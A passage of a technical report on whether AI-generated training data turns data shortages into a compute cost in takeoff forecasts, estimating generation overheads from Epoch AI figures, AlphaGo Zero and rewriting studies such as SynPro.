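# Synthetic data generation as a compute cost in models of AI takeoff

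## How takeoff models use compute, and why data is a problem for them

Synthetic data is training material that an AI model has produced, such as text, practice problems and worked solutions. Developers train new models on it, alongside material that people wrote or in place of it. Many quantitative forecasts of AI takeoff (the period in which AI goes from automating a modest share of cognitive work to automating nearly all of it) have one main input, the computing power ("compute") that developers use for training, adjusted for better algorithms. But training also takes data, and people write only so much. A common reply is that a developer with enough chips can have a model generate the missing data, so a data shortage becomes a need for more compute. The strength of that reply depends on how much compute it takes to generate the data, and on whether models can generate every kind of data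 that training needs.

### From chips to automated tasks

Forecasters count compute in FLOP. One FLOP is one arithmetic operation on a chip, and by 2023 the largest training runs had taken about 3×10^24 of them. Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, turned that count into a forecast of takeoff. The report came out under the name of Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that now goes by Coefficient Giving, and it starts from a product of three terms:

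effective compute in the largest training run = software × FLOP per dollar × dollars spent on FLOP

The last two terms multiply to give physical compute, the number of operations the chips perform. "Software" is the quality of the training algorithms relative to those of 2020. If one operation with newer algorithms does the work of ten with 2020 algorithms, it counts as ten effective FLOP. The formula represents all algorithmic progress with this one multiplier. Because the terms are multiplied together, a forecaster can project each term's growth rate separately and add the rates.

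Davidson's model then converts effective compute into the share of cognitive tasks that AI can do. His best guess is that 10^36 effective FLOP would train an AI able to do all cognitive tasks as well as a human professional, and that 10^32 would train one able to do 20% of them, with each task weighted by its economic value in 2020. The model interpolates between these figures for the shares in between. Effective training compute therefore has to grow by a factor of 10,000 during takeoff, though Davidson thought anything from a factor of 10 to a factor of 100 million was plausible.

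Takeoff time is then roughly distance divided by speed. With human investment alone, effective compute in the largest run grows by about half an order of magnitude (roughly a factor of three) each year, so crossing four orders of magnitude takes about eight years. But AI that can do some of the tasks also speeds up research on algorithms and chips and enlarges the economy that pays for the chips. With that feedback included, Davidson's best-guess settings give about five years. Across 10,000 simulations with varied settings, the median is about three years.

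The factor of 10,000 is based partly on comparisons of brain size and IQ, which suggest a much smaller gap, and partly on language models. OpenAI trained GPT-3 with about 300 times the compute of GPT-2, and Davidson guessed that two more improvements of that size might take AI from performing 20% of tasks to performing all of them. But GPT-3 was also trained on far more text than GPT-2, so the improvement came from compute and data together. Extrapolating it on compute alone assumes that data will keep pace.

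### Whether the models have a term for data

The compute-centric framework makes the simplifying assumption that effective compute alone determines how capable a model is. *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?*, a slide deck on the framework, states this assumption in similar terms. This report calls it the single-input picture.

Davidson's Open Philanthropy report models software and compute but not data or training environments (simulated tasks in which a model practises and receives a score), and it lists this as a limitation. Takeoff would be slower than modelled if data takes long to increase, and faster if data comes quickly. Davidson suggested that a fuller framework might define a "FLOP-data gap", which developers could cross with better data or more compute, and noted that the amount of high-quality data was not already doubling every one to three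 years. In the final, hand-adjusted forecast, takeoff lasts about 30% longer than in the simulations, partly because of delays in putting AI to work and partly because of unmodelled tasks such as gathering data.

Two later models have the same gap. In *GATE*, Erdil, Potlogea, Besiroglu and colleagues (2025) at Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, joined a compute-based account of AI progress to a model of the world economy. They treat effective compute, which is compute adjusted for better software, as a sufficient statistic for AI capability, meaning that the forecast needs no other measure of it. They argue that few factors rival its predictive power. *GATE* has no variable for data, and they acknowledge that this may make their automation dates too early, especially for tasks that depend on physical experiment. They name data as a priority for future versions. A footnote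 lists synthetic data among the phases of modern training, so the compute used to generate it is presumably counted in the training budget, but *GATE* doesn't estimate that compute separately or how much the data improves capability.

The AI Futures Model, released in December 2025 by the forecasters behind the *AI 2027* scenario, forecasts dates differently, by extrapolating the length of coding task that AI systems can finish. It also has no separate term for data, and its developers say it implicitly assumes that progress in data stays proportional to progress in algorithms. One of them, Eli Lifland, moved a personal median from late 2030 to mid 2032 to allow for errors in the model and for data bottlenecks that it does not represent. Lifland guessed that modelling data would lengthen timelines "a bit", at least where AI developers cannot fully rely on synthetic data.

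The software term may also include gains from better data. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), an essay from a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, points out that a large part of the measured gains in "algorithmic" efficiency may come from this source. If so, a forecaster who extrapolates the software trend is also assuming that data will keep improving at its historical rate.

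### Why data has to grow with compute

Language models read text in tokens, chunks that average about 0.8 of an English word. They store what they learn in parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model. Training compute is roughly proportional to the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. For a fixed amount of compute, a model performs best with about 20 training tokens per parameter, and researchers call a run with this ratio compute-optimal.

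If parameters and tokens must grow in proportion, data has to grow with the square root of compute. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* (2024) gives the example that 30 times more text supports a model with 30 times more parameters, and so a training run with 900 times more compute.

By this rule, closing Davidson's gap with a 10,000-fold rise in physical compute would take 100 times as much text. Better algorithms will supply part of the gap, and if chips and algorithms each contributed a factor of 100, the text would need to grow only tenfold. Epoch AI put the largest known training sets of 2024 at about 15 trillion tokens and the whole indexed web at about 500 trillion, some 30 times as much. Starting from the 2024 training sets, the web could therefore supply a tenfold increase but not a hundredfold one. AI had not yet reached the 20% mark in 2024, so training sets will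 probably be larger when the gap begins, and the web will then cover a smaller increase.

Developers also train on more text than the compute-optimal ratio implies. A smaller model trained on more text is cheaper to run for customers, so companies "overtrain". Meta's Llama 3 70B was trained on about ten times the compute-optimal amount. Training sets for language models have grown about 2.7-fold a year. Compute has grown four- to fivefold a year, which under the square-root rule implies that training sets would a little more than double. The web adds new text more slowly than that.

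How much text is there? Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024), in *Will we run out of data?*, counted the public text that people have written, discounted what is too poor to train on, and allowed for a model to read the same text several times. They arrived at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. Their 80% interval for the year in which developers use all of it ran from 2026 to 2032. The date depends heavily on training style:

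- With compute-optimal training, the stock lasts until a run of about 5×10^28 FLOP, which they expected in 2028.
- With fivefold overtraining, it lasts until 2027.
- With hundredfold overtraining, it was due to run out in 2025.

These estimates are from 2024 and should be treated with some caution, because the group has revised its forecast before. In 2022 it expected high-quality text to run out by 2024. It moved the date later because of two findings by other researchers. Carefully filtered web text can be better training data than curated books and papers, which increased the estimated supply of high-quality text about fivefold. Models can also train on the same text more than once without much loss, which increased the effective supply by another factor of two to five.

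Running out of text would not immediately stop progress, because a developer can keep enlarging the model while training it on the same text. Villalobos and colleagues call this undertraining. In their toy calculation, it is equivalent to up to two more orders of magnitude of compute-optimal scaling before the gains flatten out, or about half of Davidson's gap. Images and video could also add to the stock of training data, but it is uncertain whether they teach a model anything useful for the tasks it learns from text.

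Newer estimates have changed little. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, from September 2025, still puts the stock between 100 trillion and 1,000 trillion tokens and projects that, on current trends, frontier runs will use all of it before 2030, particularly with heavy overtraining. *Slowdown After 2028*, a forum essay, estimates that this will happen around 2029. In a September 2026 essay, Forethought judged that limited quantity and quality of data were already somewhat reducing the gains from scaling up pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from large amounts of text. It added that overall progress kept its pace through 2025 because developers found other methods, above all reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from its score.

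### Quantity, quality and coverage

All of these dates concern the amount of text, after filtering out the worst of it, but developers might also be short of data in other ways. Forethought classifies data bottlenecks by what is missing, a distinction it credits to Herbie Bradley.

A shortage of quantity means the developer needs more of what it already has, such as more encyclopedia articles or more coding exercises at the same level of difficulty. A shortage of quality means it needs better examples of skills the data already shows, such as an expert's step-by-step solution to a hard mathematics problem where the existing data has only mediocre ones. A shortage of coverage means the data lacks some knowledge or skills entirely. Forethought gives the example of operating machines in a factory. Another example is building a financial model in a spreadsheet, where the developer has plenty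 of finished spreadsheets but no record of anyone making one.

The distinction matters because a shortage of one kind is little evidence of a shortage of another. The 300 trillion tokens could run out without much effect on tasks AI already does well, and a developer could have plenty of text but no data that would teach an AI the factory job. Forethought expects quality to become harder to improve once the data is as good as the best human experts can make it, because there is then nobody better to copy. It expects coverage to fail when AI systems invent research techniques that no human has written about. The single-input picture and the exhaustion dates leave out both problems.

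### The argument that data reduces to compute

A defender of the single-input picture does not have to deny the shortage. The claim is that compute can make up for it, and it needs five steps:

1. Models can generate training data.
2. Developers, or other models, can filter it and keep the good part.
3. A new model learns about as much from the result as it would from fresh human data.
4. The compute cost of doing this is stable as the amount grows.
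5. So a need for data is really a need for more compute, and a model with compute as its only input needs at most a correction.

Models can generate training data. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned to play board games at a superhuman level from games against itself. Quantity alone is not an obstacle. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI's models were already producing about 100 billion tokens a day in early 2024, or some 36 trillion a year, which is over a tenth of the central estimate for all usable public text. In reasoning training, where a model works through problems and learns from its successes, a small amount of human material can yield far more generated text. According to Epoch AI, the Chinese company DeepSeek used tens of millions of tokens of human-made, checkable problems for its R1 model, and these led to trillions of generated tokens.

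Filtering, which means generating many candidates and discarding the bad ones, works where checking an answer is easier than producing it. Tests can check a program, and software can catch many errors in a mathematical derivation. In its 2024 analysis, Epoch AI argued that filtering may work well beyond code and mathematics, because reviewing a paper or judging a story is also easier than writing one, and language models have become reasonably good judges. A generator can also produce better text than usual by reasoning step by step before it answers.

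The data a generator writes for a new model can draw only on what the generator has already learned, what it works out while reasoning, and feedback from the checker. That feedback provides a lot of information in mathematics, but in a field with no reliable checker it is less clear where new information would come from. Forethought, which is optimistic on the whole, acknowledges that models often learn less from synthetic data than from human data, and that mixtures with some human text tend to work better than purely synthetic sets. So with current methods, step 3 looks true in some fields and only partly true in general.

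The assumption that a given amount of synthetic data will take a stable amount of compute to generate is the least supported step in the argument, and the one forecasters need most. Epoch AI estimated that replacing natural text with generated text would about double the compute for a training run, but called the estimate very speculative because nobody had shown the technique at scale in frontier pretraining. It warned that where checks are imperfect, quality may stop improving however much compute a developer adds. It also warned of model collapse, in which models get worse from training too much on other models' output. It concluded that if high-quality generation proves possible across many fields, more data "could be generated on demand by spending enough compute". Epoch left all synthetic data out of its own projections for 2030.

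Epoch AI made the argument more briefly in 2025, writing that reasoning training uses compute to generate data and offering this as a reason to think that compute limits progress more than data does. Trent Kannegieter's *Review Report of Davidson on Takeoff Speeds (2023)* objected that the formula for effective compute leaves out the quality of datasets and continued access to them, and warned that AI-written text was polluting the web and that copyright suits might close off large sources. Davidson replied with a brief version of the same argument, saying that synthetic data might eventually be higher quality than random internet text, while agreeing "directionally" about the data. Kannegieter accepted that a breakthrough in synthetic data would help, but first wanted to see that each generated example stays true to the real world and that the examples together keep the right distribution.

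Davidson's reply is fair but limited, because random internet text is a low standard. Meeting it would show that generated data can replace the most easily obtained human data, but not whether it can replace expert data or supply knowledge that nobody has recorded.

### Three ways to read the claim

The disagreement is about how much useful training signal a given amount of generation compute produces. People who say that data "reduces to compute" may be assuming quite different rates.

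In the most favourable case the rate is constant, so the thousandth unit of generation compute is as useful as the first, and generating data adds a fixed proportion to the compute for every training run. Epoch's doubling is a claim of this kind, and Davidson's framework could include it with almost no change.

The compute needed for each unit of data could instead rise as developers generate more. The generator may begin to repeat itself, the remaining problems may be so hard that few of its attempts pass the filter, or each new model may rely more heavily on the previous model's output. More compute would still produce more data, but a forecast that assumes a fixed rate would predict progress that is too fast, and its error would grow. Distinguishing a constant rate from a worsening one requires measurements at two or more levels of compute, with the same generator and filter.

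Forethought takes a position between these two. It argues that the compute needed for data rises once, when AI has to generate better data than any human could supply, and that this slows every later step by about the same proportion. Each step might take 50% longer than it otherwise would, but progress could still accelerate.

In the worst case, no amount of compute can produce some kinds of data. If no record exists of how a particular factory runs, and the generator can't work it out, more compute yields more text about factories in general but nothing about that one. This is mostly a concern about coverage, though more compute could also fail to improve quality in fields where nobody can check the answers. A takeoff model would then need a second input for such data, which grows independently of the supply of chips.

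## Calculating the compute price of generated data

Epoch AI estimated in a footnote to its 2024 analysis of scaling that generated text would about double the compute for a training run. The calculation includes several assumptions, and changing some of them changes the result by a factor of ten.

### Epoch's estimate, step by step

Suppose a developer has a frontier model and wants to train a new one with ten times the compute, but has run out of suitable text. The existing model becomes the generator, which writes the training data, and the new model is the student. The practice has a name, inference-during-training, in GovAI's *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*: a developer spends more compute on running a model so that it does a task better, and then trains on the results. (Inference is the running of a finished model, as opposed to training it.)

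Epoch AI calculated the generation overhead by dividing the compute the generator needs to write one token by the compute the student needs to train on it. At an overhead of 1, generating the data takes as much compute as training on it.

The estimate starts with the sizes of the generator and the student. In compute-optimal training runs, parameters and tokens grow in proportion, so ten times the compute means √10 (about 3.2) times as many of each. If the generator has N parameters, a student trained with ten times the generator's compute has √10 × N.

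A model needs about 2 FLOP per parameter to process a token in a forward pass, and generating text uses only forward passes. Training adds a backward pass, which computes how to adjust each parameter. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* puts the backward pass at twice the compute of the forward pass, so training takes about 6 FLOP per parameter per token. Generating a token therefore takes about a third of the compute needed to train the same model on it.

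The last step concerns quality. The generator is smaller than the student, and its ordinary output may be too poor to teach the student much. Epoch assumed that the generator could make up the difference by reasoning step by step before it writes. This takes ten times the compute per finished token, and Epoch assumed it lifts the text to the quality of a model trained with ten times the compute. So:

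overhead = (10 × 2 × N) ÷ (6 × √10 × N) = √10 ÷ 3 ≈ 1.05

Suppose a generator has 1 trillion parameters and was trained on 20 trillion tokens with 1.2×10^26 FLOP. A student with 3.2 trillion parameters needs 63 trillion tokens, and training it takes 1.2×10^27 FLOP. Generating those tokens takes another 1.3×10^27 FLOP, which roughly doubles the total compute. If natural text supplies half of the student's data, the total rises by only about half.

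### A more general formula

Epoch worked through a single case. The version below is this report's own extension of it, and it adds two things that a real developer would have to count, which are rejected text and reused text:

overhead = (k × Ng) ÷ (3 × a × m × Nt)

The inference multiplier, k, is the compute per finished token relative to plain output from the same model. Ng and Nt are the parameter counts of the generator and student models. The acceptance rate, a, is the share of generated text that passes the filter, and m is the number of training runs that use the data. The 3 is the ratio of training compute (6 FLOP per parameter per token) to inference compute (2 FLOP per parameter per token).

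| Case | k | Ng ÷ Nt | a | m | Overhead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch's case | 10 | 0.32 | 1 | 1 | 1.05 |
| One candidate in ten passes the filter | 10 | 0.32 | 0.1 | 1 | 10.5 |
| Five runs share the data | 10 | 0.32 | 1 | 5 | 0.21 |
| One in ten passes, five runs share | 10 | 0.32 | 0.1 | 5 | 2.1 |
| Generator as large as the student | 10 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3.3 |
| Plain output, no extra reasoning | 1 | 0.32 | 1 | 1 | 0.11 |

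Generating plain text takes about a tenth of the compute needed to train on it. In the other rows, nearly all of the compute comes from improving the text or discarding the bad part. The plain-output figure also applies if the student trains on the generator's reasoning as well as the finished answer, because the reasoning then counts as data. However, a token of reasoning may teach the student more or less than a token of finished text.

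A developer who draws ten answers and keeps the best one can record that in the formula as k = 10 or as a = 0.1, but recording it as both would count the same work twice. The formula leaves out the compute used for checking. A test suite for code uses very little, but a model as large as the generator that reads every candidate uses about as much per token as plain generation, and more if it reasons before it judges. Acceptance rates in practice vary a lot between fields, and later sections cover the measured overheads.

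### Whether extra inference can replace training

The most important assumption is that ten times the inference compute improves performance as much as ten times the training compute. Both factors of ten match figures in a survey, *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain et al., 2023). It compares many techniques by their compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which training compute would have to increase for a plain model to match the improved one. For step-by-step reasoning, the survey reports a gain of more than 9 on several benchmarks, using up to ten times the inference compute.

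The evidence for this was fairly thin. On two sets of mathematical word problems, the 62-billion-parameter version of Google's PaLM with step-by-step reasoning beat the 540-billion-parameter version without it, which had used about nine times as much training compute. The estimate of inference compute came from the example solutions in the prompts, which were ten times as long as the answers. The gains were mostly smaller on other benchmarks, and Davidson and colleagues again found smaller gains when they repeated the exercise with newer models.

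Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* reproduces a table of how far each technique lets inference substitute for training. The table gives no figures for step-by-step reasoning, and so no curve, because models of that period either reasoned or didn't. When answers are hard to check, generating many and choosing among them saves a factor of 10 in training for a factor of 28 in inference. With k = 28, the overhead is 3.0 instead of 1.05. When answers are easy to check, a factor of a million in inference saves a factor of 1,000 in training. That averages a factor of 100 in inference for each factor of 10 in training, which gives an overhead of 10.5. Epoch's rule of thumb was "somewhat more than" tenfold inference for tenfold training, which it rounded down to an even trade for simplicity.

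The trade is worse than even in most newer measurements. In 2025, Epoch AI returned to the question with models trained to reason. *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* fits a curve from pretraining compute to benchmark scores and uses it to estimate how many times more compute a non-reasoning model would need to match its reasoning counterpart. The estimate was about 9 for OpenAI's o1 against GPT-4o on a test of PhD-level science questions. Across models and tests, it ranged from 1 to 100, with a central estimate of about 10.

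Only about half of the gain came from the longer output, so this supports the old figure less than it seems to. The other half came from the additional training that taught the models to reason. A gain of 10 therefore splits into two factors of about 3. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote 10 to 20 times more tokens when it reasoned at length, so those tokens produced a gain of about 3. A student trained with three times the generator's compute has only 1.8 times its parameters. The overhead is then between about 2 and 4, but for a much smaller step up than Epoch had in mind.

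Ruiloba Portilla (2026), in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, grouped models into bands by training compute and compared how many tokens each band needed to reach the same score on that science test. Models trained with about 10^24 FLOP needed 1.6 million tokens, and models trained with ten times as much compute needed 111,300. Ruiloba Portilla reports the difference as 1.4 orders of magnitude, a factor of 25, but the two token counts differ by a factor of 14. The overhead is 2.6 using the factor of 25 and 1.5 using the factor of 14. Both overhead estimates are rough, because each band averages the ten best models and the comparison doesn't separate the effect of training compute from that of better algorithms in newer models.

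Toby Ord gives a wider range in Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, where he estimates that ten times more inference often helps as much as 3 to 10 times more pretraining compute. At the bottom of that range, matching a tenfold increase in pretraining compute takes a hundredfold increase in inference, and the overhead is again 10.5. Estimates of the overhead for a tenfold step therefore run from about 1 to about 10, and 2 or 3 seems a better central guess than 1.

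### Where the trade stops

The gains from raising k eventually level off. Epoch noted in its 2024 analysis that the benefit of extra inference usually levels off after one or two orders of magnitude, though it may continue further for some tasks, such as writing code with unlimited attempts. Epoch AI's *Train once deploy many AI and increasing returns* gives a slightly higher range, with returns diminishing after a few orders of magnitude. Ruiloba Portilla found a plateau among the models of every half-year period in the data. Newer models can generally use more tokens before they reach the plateau, but the gain per token shows no consistent trend.

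If a tenfold gain takes 14 to 25 times as much inference, it uses most of the range over which inference can be scaled. If it takes 100 times as much, it uses the whole range, and a developer who wants a student with 100 times the generator's compute can't reach that level by using more inference on the generator.

The trade also seems to be worst on hard material. Ruiloba Portilla compared OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b with gpt-oss-120b, which came out in the same release and took nine times the training compute. On SciCode, a benchmark of scientific programming, each additional token raised the larger model's score about five times as much as the smaller one's. On easier benchmarks the smaller model often gained as much or more. *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) finds a similar pattern in a mathematical model. There, extra sampling beats extra training when the judge that picks among the answers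 is good and the task is easy enough, and the advantage shrinks as the task gets harder. This is a problem for anyone who wants generated data mainly to teach a student model things the generator does poorly.

These measurements all show that a model with more inference scores like a larger model on some benchmark. Epoch's estimate also requires the text the model writes to teach a student as much as good natural text would. Davidson and colleagues warned that a gain on one benchmark doesn't mean the technique is as useful overall as the equivalent training compute, which tends to help everywhere. Epoch AI found essentially no improvement from reasoning on about 10% of the benchmarks it checked, and OpenAI reportedly saw little improvement in personal writing. Natural pretraining text covers all of these subjects. An even trade in mathematics is therefore weak evidence of how much compute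 it would take to replace a web crawl, and no value of k fixes the problem in subjects where reasoning doesn't help.

### How large the two models are

Epoch's student has 3.2 times as many parameters as its generator because both are compute-optimal. But Ruiloba Portilla estimates that models are shrinking relative to their compute-optimal size by about half every 15 months. If a developer trained the student 15 months after the generator, with ten times the compute, the student would have only 1.6 times as many parameters as the generator. Training on each token would take half as much compute, while generating it would take the same amount, so the overhead would rise from 1.05 to 2.1.

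Many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token, and only those active parameters count towards the compute used. Although gpt-oss-120b took more compute to train than gpt-oss-20b, it has only 1.4 times as many active parameters (5.1 billion against 3.6 billion). If gpt-oss-20b generated the training data for gpt-oss-120b with a multiplier of 10, the overhead would be about 2.4.

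A developer could push the ratio the other way by choosing a small generator. In *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026) looked for the best model size when a fixed compute budget covers both training and repeated sampling. They used the same figures as Epoch, 6 FLOP for training and 2 for inference, and fitted their scaling laws to 106 models with between 5 million and 901 million parameters. The best models were much smaller than the usual rule suggests and trained on far more text. Their measure counts a problem as solved if any sample is right, so it suits data that a developer can check automatically.

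If the generator had ten times the usual number of tokens per parameter for the same training compute, it would have 3.2 times fewer parameters, and the overhead would fall to about 0.33, assuming its output were still as good. But it would also need 3.2 times more text, which the developer was already short of. Epoch AI showed that where training and inference compute trade off evenly, total compute is lowest when the two are equal. In the worked example above, running the generator takes ten times as much compute as training it did, so by this rule the developer should train a larger generator and let it reason less. The data shortage limits this option too, because a larger compute-optimal generator needs more natural text. Generating data with little compute therefore depends partly on having had plenty of data earlier.

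### Operations and chip time

The overhead counts arithmetic operations, but developers pay for chips by the hour, and a chip doesn't do arithmetic at the same speed when training a model as when generating text. For training, Epoch assumes that chips manage about 40% of their peak arithmetic rate. When generating text, a model produces one token at a time and has to read its parameters from memory for each one, so the arithmetic units are often idle. *Why the Best GPU Doesn't Always Win*, an article from the venture capital firm Wing, compares Nvidia's H100 chip with the H200, which has the same peak arithmetic rate but more and faster memory. The H200 generates text up to 1.9 times as fast with a Llama model of 70 billion parameters.

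To convert the overhead into chip time, a forecaster multiplies it by the ratio of training utilisation to generation utilisation. If generation reached only 10% of peak speed (an illustrative figure), Epoch's 1.05 would become 4.2.

How fast a chip generates also depends on how many requests it handles at once. Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026) reports results that the benchmarking group MLCommons published in November for Nvidia's Vera Rubin NVL72 system. The system produced about 48,900 tokens a second with 1,536 requests running together, and 804 with five. The first setting is too slow for a chat service, since each user gets about 32 tokens a second and some wait nine seconds for the first one. These delays don't matter for generating training data, because no user is waiting. Bulk generation can therefore run near the high-throughput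 end of this sixtyfold range. Work in which each step depends on the last, such as an agent operating a computer, may not reach that throughput.

The conversion also changes from year to year. Li (2026), in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*, introduced an Epoch AI index that accounts for memory and communication between chips as well as FLOP. In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li combined this index with chip sales and found that the capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold while arithmetic capacity grew 2.6-fold. If training speed follows arithmetic capacity, generation capacity grew about 1.8 times as much as training capacity that year, which a forecast that fixes the overhead in FLOP would miss.

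Prices have fallen much faster than that. Ruiloba Portilla estimates that the cost of reaching a given score on a broad index of benchmarks drops about 73-fold a year. But most of this drop shouldn't be applied to the overhead. The estimate is for a fixed level of ability, whereas a developer at the frontier wants data better than existing models can easily write. In addition, the better algorithms that make generation cheaper make the student cheaper to train.

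### AlphaGo Zero as an extreme case

Epoch cited AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's 2017 Go program, as a precedent for using large amounts of compute to generate data. It said DeepMind used roughly 100 times more compute on simulated games than on training the network. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues) gives enough detail to check that ratio against the formula.

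Like AlphaZero, the program learned from self-play. Before each move it ran a search of 1,600 simulations, and the neural network evaluated one position in nearly every simulation. The network then trained to predict the move the search had favoured and the winner of the game. The generator and student are the same size here, and k is about 1,600.

In the three-day training run, AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games. The blog post *How much did AlphaGo Zero cost?* (2018) estimates 211 moves a game, or about 1 billion positions in total. At 1,600 evaluations a move, that is about 1.7 trillion evaluations. The network trained on 700,000 batches of 2,048 positions, or 1.4 billion, so it used each position about 1.4 times. If each training pass counts as three evaluations, the overhead of generating the data is 1,600 ÷ (3 × 1.4), or about 380 times the training compute. For a later 40-day run,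 with 29 million games and a larger network, the overhead is about 510 times.

These are well above Epoch's 100. The ratio of chips is closer, since by the blog post's estimate the games would have needed about 6,380 of Google's TPU chips, roughly 100 times the 64 GPUs on which DeepMind trained the network. The chips are of different kinds, so the comparison is loose, but it illustrates how much a ratio of operations can differ from a ratio of chips. DeepMind also tested a new version of the network every 1,000 training steps over 400 games, and these test games came to about 6% of the number played for training.

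After three days of training, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. On the Elo scale, where a lead of 200 points means winning about three games in four, the larger network rated 3,055 on its own and 5,185 with search. Search therefore kept producing moves far better than the network's first guess. It could do this with an inference multiplier of over a thousand, far beyond the point where Epoch expects gains on most language tasks to level off, because the rules of Go determine the winner of every game exactly and with almost no compute.

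At the same overhead, a language-model developer would need almost 4×10^29 FLOP to generate the data for a training run of 10^27 FLOP. That is about twice the compute of the largest training run that Epoch expected to be feasible by 2030.

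## Rewriting existing text: measured returns in pretraining

Developers who generate text for pretraining mostly have a model rewrite documents that people have already written. They use this method, which is more cautious than self-play, because no rule determines whether a web page is good in the way that the rules of Go determine who wins a game.

Rephrasing restates a document in new words and keeps its facts. *Synthetic Data Powering Pretraining* (Tramel, 2026), a lecture by an Nvidia researcher, gives the example of a sentence about California generating about 285 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2019, nearly a fifth of it from solar. The rewrite keeps the place, year and amounts but changes the sentence structure. Reformatting turns the document into another kind of text, such as a table, a tutorial, or a list of questions with answers. The student model usually trains on the originals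 and the rewrites together.

Developers already rewrite existing text on a large scale. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues, 2026) describes a model trained on 17 trillion tokens. More than 8 trillion of them were synthetic, including about 6.5 trillion of rephrased web text.

### Why a rewrite can beat a repeat

Repeated training on the same text typically stops helping much after about four passes, though Tramel puts the limit nearer two for models that use only some of their parameters on each token. By then the student has largely memorised the wording. A rewrite puts the same content in words the student hasn't seen, so recalling the original text doesn't help it much.

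Yu and Xiong (2026) measured this effect in *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling*. They briefly trained a student model on a separate set of reference tasks and checked how much better it then predicted a given document. A large improvement suggests that training on the document would help with those tasks. After the student had trained on its corpus many times, human documents scored 0.01 on average, while rephrased versions scored 0.32 and reformatted ones 0.29.

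Rewriting also improves the text itself. It removes menus and adverts, and it can pack more information into each token. In *Lessons from Scaling Synthetic Data for Trillion-scale Pretraining*, Maini, Dorna and colleagues (2025) trained one student model on 10 billion tokens of good web text twice. They trained another on the same text once, plus summaries of it that a model wrote from a one-line prompt. The first student averaged 45.5% accuracy on 14 benchmarks, and the second averaged 46.7%. A student trained on BeyondWeb, a more elaborate mixture of rewrites that Maini and colleagues developed at the data company DatologyAI, reached 50.4%.

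A faithful rewrite adds no facts, so it can help with a shortage of quantity or quality but not of coverage. It can make some poor text usable, which slightly enlarges the stock. In *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2026), a student model's average benchmark score rose from 11.8 to 13.0 when rewritten low-quality pages replaced half of its high-quality web text.

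In all four formats that Niklaus and colleagues tried, students trained only on rewrites did worse than students trained on a mixture of rewrites and original text. Most of the drop in performance was on tests of everyday language and common sense. The best share of synthetic text in their experiments was between 60% and 80%. *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints* (2026) cites an earlier study of more than a thousand small models in which the best share was about 30%, so no single mixture seems to be best.

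### SynPro: stretching a tenth of the text

Yu and Xiong's method, SynPro, is for data-bound training, where compute is plentiful and fresh text is scarce. They trained students of 400 million, 1.1 billion and 2 billion parameters and gave each one 10% of its compute-optimal amount of text. The training then went in rounds:

1. A generator with about 1 billion parameters writes a rephrased and a reformatted version of every document.
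2. The student trains on the originals and the rewrites until its error on the reference tasks stops falling.
3. Reinforcement learning updates the generator. It earns reward for well-written text, for staying faithful to the source, and for text that the current student would still learn from.
4. The updated generator rewrites the whole corpus again, and the new versions join the training set.

Three rounds were enough. Yu and Xiong expressed the result in effective tokens, the amount of fresh human text that would have produced the same score if the student had read it once. The score was average accuracy on nine multiple-choice benchmarks. Some measure like this is necessary because, as *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) explains, the standard scaling laws count training tokens without separating fresh ones from repeats.

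| Student | Human text | Effective tokens with repetition | Effective tokens with SynPro | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 million parameters | 0.8 billion tokens | 6.6 billion | 34.1 billion | 5.2× |
| 1.1 billion parameters | 2.2 billion tokens | 15.5 billion | 57.4 billion | 3.7× |
| 2 billion parameters | 4 billion tokens | 21.8 billion | 73.9 billion | 3.4× |

The two larger students even did slightly better than students that had trained on the same number of entirely fresh tokens.

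These gains depend on training the generator with reinforcement learning. Without it, the same two kinds of rewriting gave the smallest student a gain of only 2.1x, down from 5.2x. The generator also often made things up before this training, when only 35% of its reformatted texts were faithful to the source, compared with 96% afterward. A forecaster who assumes a fivefold gain is also assuming that the generator has had this extra training.

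The generator took a modest share of the compute. For the 400-million-parameter student, the whole run took 221 hours on an H100 chip, and training and running the generator took 26.7% of that. For the 1.1-billion-parameter student, the run took 614 hours and the generator's share was 19.2%. The generation overhead was therefore about 0.36 for the smaller student and 0.24 for the larger one. It fell because the student grew while the generator stayed the same size.

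Yu and Xiong also put the total compute at 5.0 times that of repetition for the smaller student and 2.6 times for the larger one, but those ratios cover a single pass over the human text. The ratios for a whole run are different because a student that only repeats its text stops improving sooner. At the same speed, repetition would have taken about 37 hours for the smaller student and 343 for the larger one, so SynPro took 6.0 and 1.8 times as many hours. More than half of the extra hours went to training the student for longer, and the rest to the generator.

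SynPro used slightly more chip-hours per billion effective tokens than repetition for the smaller student (6.5 against 5.6) and about half as many for the larger one (10.7 against 22). Repetition could not have caught up with more chip-hours, because it had already levelled off.

### Megadocs: the price of one more real token

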